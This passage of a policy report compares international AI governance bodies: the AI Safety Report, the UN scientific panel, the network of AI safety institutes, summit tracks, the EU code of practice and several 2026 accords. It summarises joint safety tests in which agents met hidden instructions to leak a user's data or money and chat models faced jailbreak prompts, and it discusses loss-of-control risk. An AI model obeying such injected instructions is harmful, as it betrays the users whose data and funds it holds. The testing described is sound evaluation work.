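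Another complaint is that the panel warns against relying on AI companies' own tests but relies on them itself. This is fair of its account of cyber risk, which draws heavily on Anthropic's publications about its Mythos model. It is less fair of an example Tucker and colleagues use, the growth in the length of tasks that agents can handle, because that estimate comes from METR, an independent research group.

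They also ask why the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. Critics of broad forums would expect the opposite emphasis. Catastrophic outcomes feature prominently in the executive summary, but most of the seven parts cover subjects such as jobs, languages, human rights and children. The panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the interests of the panel's best-known members.

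### The same hazards in two reports

The two AI reports allow a better comparison than most of the AI forums do, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and they appeared five months apart.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A section of seven pages | A detailed case study, and parts of other sections |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A section of seven pages | Brief mentions, mainly as a gap in the evidence |
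| Loss of control | A section of eight pages | Part of the discussion of AI agents |
| Manipulation and fake content | Two sections | One of the main themes |
| Jobs | A section | Part of a wider chapter on the economy |
| Bias, privacy and the environment | Outside the 2026 edition's focus | Covered |
| Child safety and neglected languages | Not separate subjects | Covered at length |
| Benefits of AI | Mentioned briefly | Covered at length |

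Biological weapons are the clearest case of dilution. The UN panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that scientists poorly understand how large the risk is, and it says little else on the subject. This is partly because its mandate, like the dialogue's, covers only non-military AI, so the panel considers the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse outside its remit. Limited space and time also contributed, since the main text is about 36 pages long and Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half.

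The UN panel, the broader of the two, used stronger language about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities for such a loss of control, although they are improving in relevant ways. The UN panel writes that the risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, that current oversight cannot adequately manage it, and that no reliable way exists to keep control over highly autonomous systems.

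The UN panel's material on cyberattacks is also more specific in places than the Safety Report's. The panel describes how Anthropic's model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This extra detail may have nothing to do with the panel's wider membership, because the panel had newer evidence. The Safety Report includes only evidence collected before December 2025. But the panel's 40 members, from 37 countries, were evidently still able to describe a severe danger precisely.

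The wider scope also brought in hazards that a laboratory could test for. The panel cites research in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, which multilingual tests could catch. A narrower group could have cited the same published studies, but one with members from Ethiopia, Uganda and Senegal was perhaps more likely to look for them.

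Experts in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought different AI forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of the two reports. They listed job losses, biosecurity, threats to personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks as shared concerns, and noted that both reports identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

This agreement counts against the claim that a broad panel must lose sight of technical danger, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The reports share a leader, and two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers on the Safety Report, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. Some of the agreement is therefore one group of experts repeating another. Biosecurity also counts as a shared concern even though the Safety Report devotes seven pages to biological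 and chemical risks and the UN panel's report only a few sentences. A forum that relied on the UN panel alone would learn that the danger exists, but little about how to test for it.

The fear that a UN panel of scientists would dilute the content on risk has therefore come true for biological weapons, but not for cyberattacks or loss of control. The worry about political support is harder to judge, because nearly every government that voted supported the panel but the United States did not.

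### Who has used the findings

The strongest evidence that a forum acted on either report comes from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bengio's group presented its interim findings there, and the ministers' statement described biological weapons and loss of control more precisely than any earlier or later summit text. The officials who drafted the statement may already have known the science, but the timing is consistent with the findings having influenced them.

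The later summits praised the report more than they heeded it. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, highlights thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "'if-then' safety commitments", under which a developer must take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level. The declaration from the summit that India hosted the same month contains neither thresholds nor commitments of this kind.

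Guterres opened the UN dialogue with three warnings from the panel, about the speed of AI's progress, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. The co-chairs did not include his call for common baselines for frontier systems in their areas of convergence. Some participants in the July discussion still credited the panel with extending the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. This changes what diplomats discuss, but it does not require any government to act differently.

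The Safety Report has had more influence on law. The same participants noted that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping how officials there track risks. They also said that California's law on reporting AI incidents draws on the report. California passed that law in September 2025, so it must have used an earlier edition. Neither government needed an international forum's approval to use the findings.

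In a further sign of interest, the Chinese-led World Internet Conference cited both reports in its November 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The paper, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as European researchers, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. It recommends comparable safety tests and joint responses to incidents, but commits no company or government to either.

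The Montreal Protocol obliges its members to review their controls in light of each assessment by the ozone panels, so they have to decide whether existing limits are enough. An AI forum could adopt a similar rule without waiting for better science. The UN's AI panel only has to present its findings to the dialogue, and governments don't have to respond. They could promise to answer each report in writing, or ask the panel precise questions, such as which results on a cyberattack test should worry a hospital regulator. The panel has offered to take on new tasks that governments set.

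There may be little time for such an exchange. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and its members serve until early 2029. Unless governments extend the dialogue beyond its May 2027 session, the panel will outlast the forum it is supposed to advise.

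## Small working groups and restricted tracks

A scientific panel depends on evidence that others produce, and evidence about frontier models often comes from the companies selling them. Nine countries and the EU have set up institutes to produce their own evidence, and these institutes work together in a network. The network is small, technical and separate from the large forums, so its record helps show whether a restricted group can keep a risk agenda precise.

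### Ten members and three joint tests

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to create the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency. At the meeting, technical staff discussed AI-generated fakes, model testing and risk assessment with AI developers and academics.

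The membership has not changed since, but in December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its current name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The network had only ten members when it dropped the word "safety", two months before the New Delhi declaration did, so a large membership is not needed to explain why the word fell out of favour.

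The testing work continued under the new name. The network's guide for outside testers, completed in July 2026, explains how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and get a model's best performance, so that tests do not underestimate what it can do. The AI Security Institute says members plan to write more guidance on AI agents.

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. The trial did not test for severe dangers, but it showed that small differences in method could change the results. Governments need to understand these effects before they agree on what score should cause alarm.

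*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which Singapore led in early 2025. It covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated the prompts, Singapore ran them, and people in each institute judged the answers. Another AI model also judged them, so the testers could see whether it was a reliable substitute for human judges.

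The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models behaved with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were requests for something harmful, such as a fake identity. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

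| | Chat test | Agent test (fraud and data leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size of the full set in each language | 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Acceptable results, better model | 85% on average | 46% on average |
| Acceptable results, weaker model | 74% on average | 23% on average |
| Disagreement between people and AI judges | Up to 19%, depending on language | 15% to 41%, depending on language and judge |

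The chat models were usually a little safer in English than in other languages. The gap was largest for jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But both models handled privacy worse in English, so testers cannot assume that English is always safest.

The AI judge often missed answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human judges did not.

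The agents scored much lower partly because they could fail without doing anything harmful. Refusing a harmless task or being unable to complete it also counted as a failure, and in English this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. The two tests also used different models and tasks, so the drop from 85% to 46% does not measure how much more dangerous agents are. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of language and model only once and treat the figures as a rough guide.

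The most useful results for a forum were about method. The Canadian team found that some prompts on intellectual property did not work under Canadian law. For example, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model can legally reproduce it there. A panel of experts from one country might have missed this problem.

### Who ran the models

The ten members had different roles in this work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in the three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but is not recorded as running a model in any of the three.

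This division had a visible drawback. The AI judges in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the judges' errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the scoring tools, and India is not a member. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

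Letting one institute run everything also makes the results easier to compare. If ten teams use slightly different settings, nobody can tell whether a model is less safe in Korean or the Korean team ran it differently. Japan and Australia dealt with this in the chat test by repeating the Japanese and Mandarin runs themselves. More members could do the same if they had the computers and staff. Canada did not run any models either, so national wealth does not fully explain who did. The records do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

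Kenya's contribution is modest evidence for broadening membership, because a country with no frontier developer added hazards for the test to cover. But joining the network did not give Kenya the means to repeat the test on next year's models.

A small membership also did not keep the most important member, the United States, involved. It chaired the network at its launch but took no part in the agent test eight months later. The United States does much of its testing directly with companies. According to Tanner and colleagues, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test models before release, and had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

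*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised the network against trying to share this kind of access. Companies might stop volunteering their models if ten governments could see the results, and details of an unreleased system could help others copy it. So the most sensitive tests involve only one government and one company, while the network works on methods that everyone can use.

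Even ten members may be too many for some projects. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest working groups of the members with the most interest and expertise, so that the work is not limited to what every member can support. South Korea and Singapore have since worked as a pair to test whether agents leak data in customer service and office tasks, as described in Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

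### Should the network admit China?

China is the obvious gap in the membership. It has frontier developers, and people around the world use its open models. If the network's testing methods never reach Chinese laboratories, a model that many countries rely on may be released without those tests. Chinese researchers could also contribute to the network's work. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has built a widely used testing platform and a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

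Opponents of admitting China worry mainly about what it would learn. Techniques for drawing out a model's hidden abilities can help a rival build stronger systems, and results on cyberattacks may be sensitive for national security. American officials have also raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. Admitting China would add a major AI power to the network, but if its presence made other members less open, they could withhold much of the information worth sharing.

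It was also unclear for a time who would represent China. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the launch as a bid to join international discussions. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls the association a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. That would make it hard for other members to know who could keep a promise.

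China may not want to join. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that a country with ambitions to lead AI governance would not look good following a trend set by Britain and the United States. Some Chinese commentators have still objected to exclusion. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion article in a state newspaper, argued that global norms need China because of its role in the technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), written for the World Internet Conference, proposed putting the UN at the centre of AI governance and argued that "technology control" leaves less room for countries to cooperate.

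Adan, Guest and Araujo propose a compromise with three levels of membership. Core members would vote and have access to everything the network shares. Associates would join working groups without voting, and observers would help with particular projects. China could be an associate, or individual Chinese laboratories could be observers on a project with a fixed end date, so that if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project.

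The joint tests suggest that this could work. The chat test used public datasets and models that anyone can download, and Singapore put the prompts online, so Chinese testers could have taken part without seeing anything secret. They would have helped with the Mandarin and Cantonese testing, which institutes elsewhere had to cover. Secrecy is a much stronger objection for unreleased models, but the network does not test those together.

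Despite China's exclusion, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative at the AI for Good summit in July 2026 for organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and benchmarks. If two groups of countries develop different tests for the same danger, their governments will find it harder to agree on which results are dangerous.

China's leaders have also begun to use some of the same language about risk. In a speech in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, as Rebecca Arcesati notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026). Arcesati doubts that he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, sees safety as one of the few subjects where American and Chinese interests may begin to overlap.

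### A core track inside the summits

Velasco and colleagues would include China in a restricted group within the AI summits. They propose two tracks. The core track would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and any political declaration would come mainly from it. The second would discuss public-interest uses of AI, with more countries and an agenda set by the host.

Countries would qualify for the core track through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts, or existing or planned regulation. The memo suggests Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Leading AI companies would attend, possibly as observers. Two of the memo's contributors worked for Google DeepMind, which would probably get one of those places.

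Core members would set the track's agenda through a committee and choose each host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would jointly plan several summits at a time, so that a new host government could not easily abandon its predecessor's work. The core group would also meet between summits for technical discussions.

At the Bletchley summit, all 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration on the first day. On the second, a smaller group without China met the heads of AI companies and agreed on plans for governments to test new models before and after release. The smaller group reached a more specific agreement, as supporters of restricted tracks would expect, but this may have been due more to the presence of the companies that owned the models than to the exclusion of twenty or so governments.

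The core track would face a challenge to its legitimacy because, as Velasco and colleagues accept, people may see it as a small club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. At the Copenhagen climate conference, this kind of resentment helped stop the full membership from adopting a text that a small group had written. Such resentment would do less harm to an agreement on training frontier models, which only a few governments would have to carry out. A system for reporting AI-assisted attacks would need many more countries, and those left out of the drafting might not cooperate.

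Deciding who should be included is harder than the list suggests. It includes every member of the ten-member network except Kenya, even though Kenya's institute had helped to test AI models. If computing power were the main criterion, the United States and China would qualify far more clearly than the other fourteen. The EU and five of its member states would hold six of the sixteen places. Members could write clearer criteria, but they would also be judging who gets to join them.

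Under the hosting rule, only core members could host a summit, so Switzerland could not have hosted the 2027 summit, even though Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues that the major AI powers will attend.

A more serious difficulty is that the sixteen may not want a stricter text. All of them signed the vague New Delhi declaration. Excluding the other signatories would not change what they want, though core members might speak more frankly in a smaller group.

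Cooperation between hosts would not necessarily have kept safety on the agenda either. At the 2025 Paris summit, the previous, current and next hosts were South Korea, France and India, and both France and India wanted a broad agenda. The core committee might have resisted, but under the proposal hosts would keep the final say over what their summit delivers.

Velasco and colleagues propose connecting the summits to the UN by coordinating meeting dates and sharing information. The 2027 calendar suits this fairly well, since the UN dialogue meets in New York in early May and the Geneva summit follows about seven weeks later. The summit could ask developers for a commitment, with a deadline, on a hazard that delegates described in New York. Countries outside the core track could then raise a danger without helping to draft the response, but this would work only if core members chose to listen.

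### Nearly a thousand participants and thirteen drafters

The EU also combined broad participation with a small drafting group when it produced a code of practice for its AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code explains how they can do so. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and other participants took part in the process, which began in September 2024, but the text was written by 13 independent experts who served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups.

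The chairs published three drafts and then a final version in July 2025. Participants could send written comments and attend meetings, but none had a veto. The main list of risks became shorter during drafting.

| Hazard | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list |
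| Loss of control | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| AI that automates AI research | Main list | A capability that may add to other risks | A capability that may add to other risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Optional list | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

Moving discrimination to the optional list caused the loudest protest. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that developers would no longer have to assess it. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, complained that the draft narrowed a law that elected politicians had already agreed on. Reporters Without Borders left the process because the draft did not treat threats to reliable news as a main risk.

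The chairs partly conceded. The final code requires developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, as well as assessing the four on the main list. A developer can conclude that one of these other risks, such as discrimination, is not a systemic risk of its model, but it has to assess the four main risks, such as cyberattacks, in every case.

Having nearly a thousand participants did not dilute the work on severe dangers. They wanted the code to cover more subjects, but the chairs' final main list was still close to the concerns of the Seoul ministers. Whether this strengthened the code depends on what counts as a technical risk. The shorter list left out discrimination, which testers can measure, sometimes more easily than loss of control.

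Having a small group draft the text does not give all participants equal influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the largest developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society had far fewer chances to speak. But developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, saying it went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

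An international forum could copy the code's drafting method, but it would have no law like the AI Act to back its text. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. The code's chairs could therefore write a demanding text without first persuading every company to accept it.

### The G7, the Paris Call and the White House Accord

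The G7 has no such law, but it has few members and its own AI process. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 during Japan's presidency, developers report publicly on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. In May 2026 the G7 presented an update to this reporting system alongside a meeting of its digital ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts at Évian the following month did not mention the process.

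The leaders gave more attention to children. They committed to designing AI services with safety in mind, to adapting chatbots' language to a user's age, and to acting against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These hazards are specific and companies can test for them, so the agenda changed more than it weakened. Companies can also keep filing their reports without a mention from the leaders. But a small membership does not guarantee continuity if seven allies can leave out their own main tool for overseeing advanced AI.

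The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a more recent example. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

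The Paris Call had only sixteen signatories, so it should have been easier to make precise than a declaration by 90 states, but it was still imprecise. The sixteen companies at the Seoul summit had at least accepted a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. The Paris Call also lacked some of the most important actors, as the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. As of early December, neither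 deadline has passed.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts within six weeks, so the companies' willingness does not explain why only one has dates. A likelier reason is that the American government has more power over them than France and Canada do. It had already held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and it is a major customer for AI, so ignoring the Accord's voluntary commitments could hurt their business.

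The Accord is also less international than any other text discussed here. One government negotiated it with companies it can regulate, and no Chinese developer signed. The Accord may do more for safety than the Paris Call, but other countries will have no say in the standards and will have to rely on American auditors to learn whether the companies meet them.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

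The United States has also formed a group with other governments for a very different purpose. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The group is close in size to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 29 signatories when its founding agreement was signed in July 2026, and to Bletchley, which had 29 participants, counting the EU.

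| Group | Signatories | Main purpose | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 29 | Understanding the dangers of frontier AI | Major AI powers, including the United States and China, and selected others |
| Pax Silica, 2026 | 24 | Securing supplies of chips, AI technology and minerals | The United States and its partners |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 | Helping countries build and use AI | China and mainly emerging economies, none of them Western |

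Groups of similar size can have different agendas. The Bletchley Declaration named severe risks, while the first large project under Pax Silica is a digital platform for certifying where chips and minerals come from and speeding up their shipment. American officials plan to try it in Panama's ports and have offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three agreements. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

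Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, and less than two weeks later its minister was at the UN dialogue asking for multilingual tests and incident reports that regulators could exchange. The government took up supply chains in Pax Silica and safety at the UN dialogue because the two forums had been set up for different purposes.

Who joins also matters, since a founder can choose a purpose that suits the members it wants. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China tells DigiChina that China is betting on developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not help write. An organisation of such countries will probably spend more time on access than on testing. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that the plan is working.

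Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were sceptical of both groups. They thought the Chinese organisation was more about optics than clear commitments, and complained that Pax Silica had no public roadmap. Several feared that the two groups together would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing.

Either group could still become useful for safety if its leading member wanted that. The action plan Chinese officials released in Shanghai lists security governance as one of its eight areas. A reliable record of where advanced chips go could also help governments check compliance with a future limit on large training runs, although the Panama project is meant to speed up customs.
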